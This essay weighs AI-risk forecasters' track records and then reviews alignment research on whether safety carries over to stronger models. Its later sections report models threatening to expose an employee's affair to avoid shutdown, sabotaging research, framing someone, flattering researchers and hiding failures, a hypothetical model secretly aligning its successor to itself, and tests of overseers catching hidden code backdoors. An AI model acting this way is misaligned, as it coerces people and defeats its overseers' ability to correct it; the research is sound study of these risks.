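Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both take the danger from AI seriously, but they have long disagreed about how suddenly it will arrive. Christiano expects AI to attract enormous investment and change the economy before it can overpower anyone, while Yudkowsky expects life to look fairly normal until shortly before the end. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term question on which these views led to different forecasts and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before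 the contest could win gold under its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. A few months later Christiano published the terms in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an outsider gives to one of them relative to the other. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%, against Christiano's 8%, an AI winning gold would have a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08, or 2, and would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit.

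Yudkowsky won when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a score of 35 out of 42 for Google's Gemini Deep Think.

A forecaster at 16% still doesn't expect the event to happen, so Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano but hardly foresaw the result. Soon after the terms appeared, one trader on an online prediction market pushed the price for an AI gold medal down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above both forecasts. (The experts in the 2022 tournament were closer to Christiano.)

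Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He said in advance that a gold medal without that problem would change his mind less, and Gemini missed it but solved the other five. He had thought that an AI's gold medal might owe a lot to luck, because AI would have four attempts, four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and specialised programs can mechanically solve certain kinds of geometry and algebra problems. But the 2025 winners were general-purpose language models that wrote out their proofs, so specialised programs don't explain the result.

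Christiano first suggested that people who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. One reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to hardly update. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight on other questions makes sense only if those questions require the same skill as predicting AI's progress in mathematics.

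It is also unclear which premise the bet tested. The bet grew out of an argument about whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps, but an early gold medal is mainly evidence that AI advanced fast. Christiano expected progress to be both slow and smooth, and people often conflated the two. Someone could lose this bet and still be right that progress is smooth. The bet had no bearing on how hard alignment is.

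### Investment and smooth progress

In 2025, a participant in a LessWrong discussion reread part of the 2021 exchange and judged that Christiano had done slightly better overall. Christiano had predicted larger investment, revenue and economic effects before AI reached human level, and steadier improvement in coding. The participant thought Yudkowsky had done better on the Olympiad, but found the rest hard to score because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. Revenue has since grown a great deal, and according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026.

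Yudkowsky made so few predictions because he thought that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending current trends, and that they differed mainly about what happens when those trends break. Christiano answered that this made their positions unequal, because his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that near-term events could prove wrong. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear-cut case that would resolve in time. Christiano proposed four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, which he gave a 25% chance, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

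If Yudkowsky's view implies nothing special about the near future, the Olympiad result can't do much to support it. An older version of his view did imply something about how AI would progress. In 2008 he argued that AI would probably make a sudden local leap to far beyond human ability, over weeks or hours rather than years. Scott Alexander later illustrated such a leap with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI took more than a year to go from Olympiad gold to solving famous open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. By October 2026, according to Todd, it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. That is very fast for mathematics but slow enough for people to watch it happen, though the leap Yudkowsky described may still come.

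Christiano's better record of predicting how smooth AI progress would be is relevant to superhuman AI because the incrementalists' case depends on progress being gradual. Their case also depends on the lessons from one model applying to the next, which neither revenue nor coding scores can show.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel worried that many people were adopting this view simply because Yudkowsky held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argues that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

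Garfinkel cites two of Yudkowsky's predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Another example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small group of programmers in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that could improve its own code, without much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, both of which turned out to be central to modern AI. Garfinkel admits that Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

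Garfinkel's other examples are about Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, in Garfinkel's opinion, the case for it still had crucial gaps. Later Yudkowsky emphasized "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to infer how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel thinks critics have shown that these arguments are weak.

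Those last examples aren't really a track record, because no observed outcome shows the arguments to be wrong. A reader has to judge whether the critics are right.

Yudkowsky's failed predictions about nanotechnology and the 2001 project are evidence about his temperament, but they don't test any premise he relies on now. Garfinkel thinks they show a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence, and he notes that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. The predictions are also a quarter of a century old. Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up something a 20-year-old wrote, though he thinks people's style of thinking at that age tends to last.

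The 2008 debate is more useful, because a sudden takeoff was central to the early case for catastrophe. Yudkowsky no longer seems to rely on the idea of an AI built in a basement, since the dangerous AI in his 2025 book trains on 200,000 chips. Yet his confidence in catastrophe rose from around 50% to near certainty while this part of his view was losing support. Other evidence may justify the rise, since AI advanced quickly and nobody solved alignment. But when someone gives up a central premise and becomes more confident in the conclusion, outsiders have reason to ask how much the conclusion depended on that premise.

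Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked his examples and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. He defends the selection by saying that Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. A list of chosen misses can still show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about the end of the world before, which is worth knowing when someone claims to be nearly certain of it, but it can't show how often he is right.

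Yudkowsky's own list of successes has the same weakness. He believes that he came out of his debate with Hanson better than Hanson did, and that he recognised the importance of advanced AI before most people. One critic refused to count such claims as a track record because nobody had scored them as numerical forecasts, but then shared Garfinkel's post, whose examples are no easier to score. Another commenter called this a double standard, which seems fair, since a critic who excludes unscored successes should also exclude unscored failures.

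### Originality and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's whole method. He argued that weather forecasters all answer the same questions, but in a new field somebody has to come up with the questions, and that person will get many things wrong. He thought most people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky had them only because they never made any big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but after correcting for that he would still give Yudkowsky's worldview considerable weight, because coherent worldviews are rare.

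Garfinkel replied that Ngo was conflating whether Yudkowsky is unusually original with whether his probabilities deserve unusual trust. Garfinkel granted the originality, but said that his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the danger was closer to 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that such numbers matter much in practice. He imagined an organisation whose work is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then weight the result at 30% and Ngo's figure at 70%. The funder's probability would be 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2. That is only about twice Ngo's own figure, and a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in funding this kind of work.

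Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered with a case in which the estimated probability matters a lot. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one in 10,000 possible futures, but if the danger is below 50%, it does so in more than half of them. Ngo replied that people who adopt Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also adopt his doubt that money can do much to reduce it.

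Garfinkel's distinction seems right for an outsider who wants to know how dangerous superhuman AI is. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but it doesn't support a particular number. Ngo's correction also depends on how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Ngo halves the 90% as an illustration, and there are far too few scored forecasts to show whether the right factor is a half, a tenth or something else.

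### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo got a lot right. His story has chatbots, models that write "notes to self" before they answer, and groups of models that call on one another and check each other's work. Developers now call the notes chain of thought and the groups agent frameworks. In the story, AI revenue covers the cost of training by 2023, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. The story also has hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, a number he now thinks was too low, while AI still has no effect on economic growth.

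Kokotajlo also made clear mistakes. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He thought developers would produce good agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. His largest mistake was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. He says he was probably wrong about this, but adds that the propaganda may be as influential as he predicted without anybody realising. Platforms don't publish the data needed to check this, so he can't count it as a correct prediction.

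Kokotajlo says that at each stage he asked what developers could obviously do next with the technology they had, and that he was lucky with the exact years. This method does more than extend a trend, and its success supports the premise that developers will keep building more autonomous AI as soon as they can. Arguments about superhuman AI also need that premise, because someone has to build it. His record is weaker on how companies, governments and the public would behave once they had the technology, which was the subject of the propaganda forecast. Their behaviour will help decide whether people can contain a dangerous AI.

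Collier found the 2021 story alarmingly accurate and asked how much that should raise a reader's confidence in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier story but more technological upheavals, including an intelligence explosion.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) uses the record more freely. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, says of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "He got it all right," then lists exceptions, such as predicted propaganda that did not appear and American chip restrictions that came in 2022 instead of 2024. A few paragraphs later he summarises a scenario in which misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.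 Those successes are a good reason to take its account of coding agents seriously, but the step from coding agents to an AI that turns on people needs other support.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's check of its own scenario. It compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, so 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. In February 2026 the overall figure for the numerical predictions was about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

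| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A valuation of $500 billion for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| Revenue of $18 billion a year at the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |
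| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Revenue of $38 billion a year at the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic |

The 65% depends a good deal on how the authors average. They group the predictions by subject first, because seven of the 15 are about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete has two possible scores, slightly ahead of schedule or 66%, because the graph the authors first published contained an error and didn't match their model.

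In a second grading in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low, so the rise from 65% may partly reflect the change in which predictions were graded. They judged the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, "very on-point" and the mid-2026 chapter, on China, more of a miss. Todd, who compared many forecasts from the same period, ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate, though he takes its overall pace from the authors' own grading.

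Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have also kept revising their forecasts of when AI will be able to take over coding. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. Their medians are more than two years apart even though they share the scenario's record and study the same evidence, so someone who trusts that record still has to decide whose forecast to believe.

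### Predictions about what AI will want

Almost everything in these gradings concerns products, money, computing power and the speed of research. The 2025 chapters of *AI 2027* do include a passage on alignment, in which the leading company's AI often flatters researchers and sometimes hides evidence of failure in staged tests. Its developers can't tell whether it is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. This describes the real situation quite well, but it doesn't favour one view of superhuman AI over another, since Barak and MIRI would both accept that current models misbehave at times and that tests of their honesty are imperfect. AI Futures Project also concedes that the passage on how developers train models was already true when the scenario came out.

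The claims that matter most for extinction come later in the story, when AI systems far more capable than today's act on goals of their own. The authors examined those possible goals in separate research. In one of the story's two endings, the race to build stronger AI continues. In the other, which the authors added to show a more hopeful outcome, the race slows down. Both endings start from roughly the same premises and share all the chapters that anyone has graded. Even if every prediction up to the end of 2026 had come true in the month predicted, that success would have been equally likely under either ending.

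One prediction Kokotajlo made in 2021 comes closer to the subject of superhuman AI risk. He wrote that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could seemingly gain from treachery, that the results would be confusing, and that people would argue about them. Collier agrees that this happened often in 2025. The forecast was perceptive, but he was predicting that researchers would fail to settle the question of AI treachery, so its success doesn't help settle it.

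### Rodney Brooks and slow machines

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the longest scored records among people who doubt that AI will transform the world quickly. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

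Most of Rodney Brooks's predictions name a year before which something will not happen. He said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He also said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Anyone who expects little progress would also do well on predictions like these, but many readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic, and he was right.

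He sometimes scores himself generously. In 2018 he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. They are also a form of deep learning, so it's doubtful that they fit the prediction. He keeps a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived but depends on people behind the scenes, such as the remote staff who advise Waymo's cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he also scored seven predictions before their dates had passed because he judged the outcome already clear.

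His record mainly tests his judgment of how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a reliable machine that many people use. That timing is also relevant to catastrophe. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans by 2030 because it would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. If he is right, an AI that needed machines to replace human workers would have to wait much longer. Kokotajlo's error about chip factories also suggests a longer wait, although he denies that he generally expects physical things to change too quickly, and notes that in 2021 he predicted there would be no self-driving cars.

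However, Brooks bases his timelines on 50 years of watching human engineers, and the pace could change if superhuman AI did the engineering. His scored predictions also have little to do with purely digital work such as mathematics and coding, where AI has advanced fastest, and they don't cover what a superhuman AI would try to do.

Brooks shows good judgement about the limits of his knowledge. In 2018 he nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject, and the price never came close to $200 again.

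### Gary Marcus and the limits of language models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts, more specifically, that larger language models will lead to human-level AI. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that no AI system would be able to do more than four of ten demanding tasks by the end of that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* also rates it correct. The tasks come from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Under the published terms, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

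Marcus scored his 2024 predictions seven out of seven, but a critic on LessWrong gave him 3.25 and allowed that four or even five might be defensible. Much of the argument was about his prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, so Marcus counted the prediction as correct. The critic counted it as wrong because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Some readers agreed with Marcus. The score for a prediction this vague depends mostly on what the scorer already thinks of AI.

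A forecasting record also depends on which predictions are included. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the loudest public claims about AI, and only one of the first five to be settled came true. Its misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk has since made a similar forecast for the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against him both times and got no reply. Someone who reads only the Ledger will conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, but Todd, who looked mostly at surveys and forecasting panels, found that people underestimate it.

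Marcus has a poor record on mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success with unsolved problems, and Marcus called Schmidt's 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Many AI researchers also expected slow progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. When OpenAI released a large set of results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might only exploit a field in which computers can check the answers.

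Marcus's predictions test whether the current approach will soon produce AI as general and reliable as a person. If he is right, superhuman AI is probably further off than Kokotajlo thinks. The delay would be reassuring, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect a good outcome. Superhuman AI would also probably differ in design from today's language models, and Barak accepts that lessons from current models may not apply in that case.

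## Experiments on whether alignment success carries over to stronger models

Few of the forecasts scored so far were about what AI systems try to do. Researchers who train and test models have more direct evidence about that, and some now worry much less than they did. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. He thinks current methods will be enough.

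### What the reassured researchers infer

In the 2010s, many leading AI systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach human values to a system like that. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up what people mean by words like "helpful" and "harmless", so alignment training only has to draw on ideas the model already has.

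Like Barak, Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend. In the resulting plan, each aligned model helps developers align a slightly smarter successor, a process he compares to mathematical induction. His starting case is Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model that he considers very well aligned.

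Good behaviour in current models can justify a fall as large as Dalrymple's only for someone who expected most of the danger to be visible by now. The middle of his old range, 45%, can be divided between early dangers, which would already have shown up as misbehaviour, and late dangers, which appear only in superhuman systems. If the good behaviour of current models rules out the early dangers completely, he must have given the late dangers only about 3.8 of the 45 percentage points to end at 6.5%, the middle of his new range, since 3.8/(3.8 + 55) is about 6.5%. An equal split would have brought him down only to 29%. Someone who put all 45 points on late dangers wouldn't have moved at all, and MIRI's researchers are close to that position.

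Dalrymple may have had other reasons too, since he is optimistic about using AI to oversee stronger AI. But an outsider who adopts his new number because models behave well also adopts a view about when misalignment would become visible, and good behaviour so far can't confirm that view.

Some people dispute that current models behave well. When Garriga-Alonso wrote that models are honest unless someone pushes them not to be, one reader replied that they lie every day. This reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like exactly what the reader wanted. Others thought the model was making mistakes, and that any invented quotation would resemble the one requested. More capable models should make such mistakes less often, but if the model had learned to please people instead of telling them the truth, greater capability might only make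 the inventions harder to catch.

### Why others see progress and still worry

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human. Hubinger is still very worried about future models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says basic methods for overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but a lot of things start to break down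 once models are "qualitatively very superhuman".

These three argue that current methods have worked on models whose behaviour people can judge, and that this gives limited evidence about models whose behaviour people can't judge. They aren't predicting that current methods will fail. A developer can tell that a threat to expose someone's affair is wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether a superhuman model's design for its successor contains a deliberate flaw.

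Hubinger's main objection to the induction argument is that a misaligned model wouldn't have to take over the world itself. Developers will probably use it to help build the next model, and if it could align that model to itself instead of to people, it could leave the takeover to its more capable successor. Garriga-Alonso replied that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of the previous one, and that he would expect signs of sabotage in its written reasoning. Hubinger doubts this because some sabotage needs very little reasoning, such as reversing the sign of a number to spoil an experiment.

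They also disagree about whether each step will stay small. Hubinger argues that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another participant in the exchange answered that this depends on the units. If successive models can complete tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the difference between one model and the next grows from one hour to four, but each model still handles tasks only twice as long as the last. Oversight will become harder if its difficulty depends on the difference rather than the ratio, and a graph of capabilities can't show whether it does.

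Published risk estimates are hard to compare because they can assume different amounts of future safety work. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate and the world invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple expects roughly the same risk even with no further progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He expects problems to become especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then have many more options, including hiding what it does.

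### Weak models that supervise strong ones

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise superhuman AI, so researchers have used a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The best-known experiment is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, often incorrectly. They trained a much stronger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

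Their measure is the share of the gap between the weak model and the perfectly supervised one that the strong model closes:

performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the strong model's accuracy.

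On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. But they usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and that task is the closest of the three they tried to how developers actually align models. (The third was chess puzzles.)

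Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and humans supervising superhuman models. First, superhuman models may be very good at predicting human mistakes because they have been trained on so much human writing, so they could learn to reproduce those mistakes instead of correcting them. A small model's errors may have been harder for the strong models in the experiment to imitate. Second, GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out skills it had already learned. A superhuman model would have no such text to learn superhuman skills from.

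The strong models also had no incentive to underperform. The experiment tests whether a cooperative model can outperform its weak supervisor, but not whether the supervisor would detect a model that was working against it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that AI has made rapid progress on a small version of the problem. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working on their own, recovered 97% after another five days. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics tasks it wasn't designed for, but only 47% on coding tasks. Such experiments are meant to predict whether a method will carry over to larger models, but when Anthropic tried this one in the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it produced no significant improvement.

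In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) set weaker models to oversee stronger, hostile ones in four games, including one where the overseer looks for a backdoor hidden in computer code. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. They calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next overseer. This is much like the induction Garriga-Alonso proposes. The success rate was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower when the overseen system was stronger.

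These figures aren't the chance of losing control of AI, because the games assume that the stronger model is trying to win, and Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can prevent that. Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that weak supervision can work quite well on a cooperative model and badly on a hostile one, so developers still need to know which kind they have. Garriga-Alonso accepts that a proper test of weak supervisors may have to wait until models are superhuman.

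### Training that carries over to new situations

A narrower question is whether alignment training works in situations unlike those it covered. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

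In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they couldn't have read about them. The table shows Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the chunks of text that models process, usually a word or part of one.

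| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

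In the advice, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour.

Training on situations like the test improved behavior much less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score was therefore a very misleading guide to its behavior in those situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

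They also have an idea of why the better training worked. Anthropic had trained the older models to behave well mostly in conversation, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools to act on its own. A model given the Kyle scenario seemed to treat it as the opening of a dramatic story and do what AIs often do in fiction. Misbehaviour rose when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories in which AIs behave admirably cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories resembled the test. The benefit of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

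Whether this success extends to stronger models depends on whether the explanation still holds for them. If models misbehave because they imitate fictional AIs, then better stories may help at any level of capability. But better stories may do little about goals a model acquires because training rewards them. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating, and they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow.

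They also describe several of their findings as surprising, so the team deserves credit for discoveries, not for successful forecasts.

A model's behaviour in training can reveal little about what it has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used. This is encouraging because developers can use the documents to influence what a model learns, but a developer who looks only at the alignment training can't tell how the model will behave in other situations.

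In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious method also failed to carry over and the successful ones took many attempts to find. Lindsey's report makes it hard to assume that a technique will carry over just because it worked where developers tried it.

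All these experiments put a model in a new situation without making it more capable or giving it a real chance to overpower anyone. The induction argument also requires alignment success to carry over to more capable models. Some evidence of this comes from Anthropic, which has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But the company changed other parts of the training at the same time, so it can't say how much these methods contributed, and people could still correct all of these models.

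### Low risk because of limited ability

Someone can be right that current models are safe, but for a reason that won't hold for stronger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they probably weren't hiding strong abilities, and partly because experience with earlier Anthropic models made severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The report listed as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

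Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

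A correct judgement of this kind earns little trust later, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two people agree that a model with dangerous goals would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such goals, and the pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance. They therefore put this year's risk at 0.1% and 0.9%, and both can call that low. If the year passes safely, the likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.991, or about 1.008 in the optimist's favour. Now suppose the next model would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it had dangerous goals, and neither person has changed their view of how likely such goals are. Their estimates become 5% and 45%. The gap between them has grown from 0.8 to 40 percentage points, and having been right about the weaker model hardly helps to settle who is right about the stronger one.

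METR had relied on the same reason a year before, in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because of Opus 4's "limited capabilities". Someone who called the risk low in both years has been right twice, but limited ability helps to explain both results, so they don't count as two successful tests of alignment.

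That protection is getting weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that an AI tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. By then, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, to write software and produce training data.

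Anthropic also monitors whether AI is speeding up AI research, and treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In August the company said its models had not reached that threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. If so, the models were safe partly because they lacked abilities they were helping developers build.

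### Models that recognise tests

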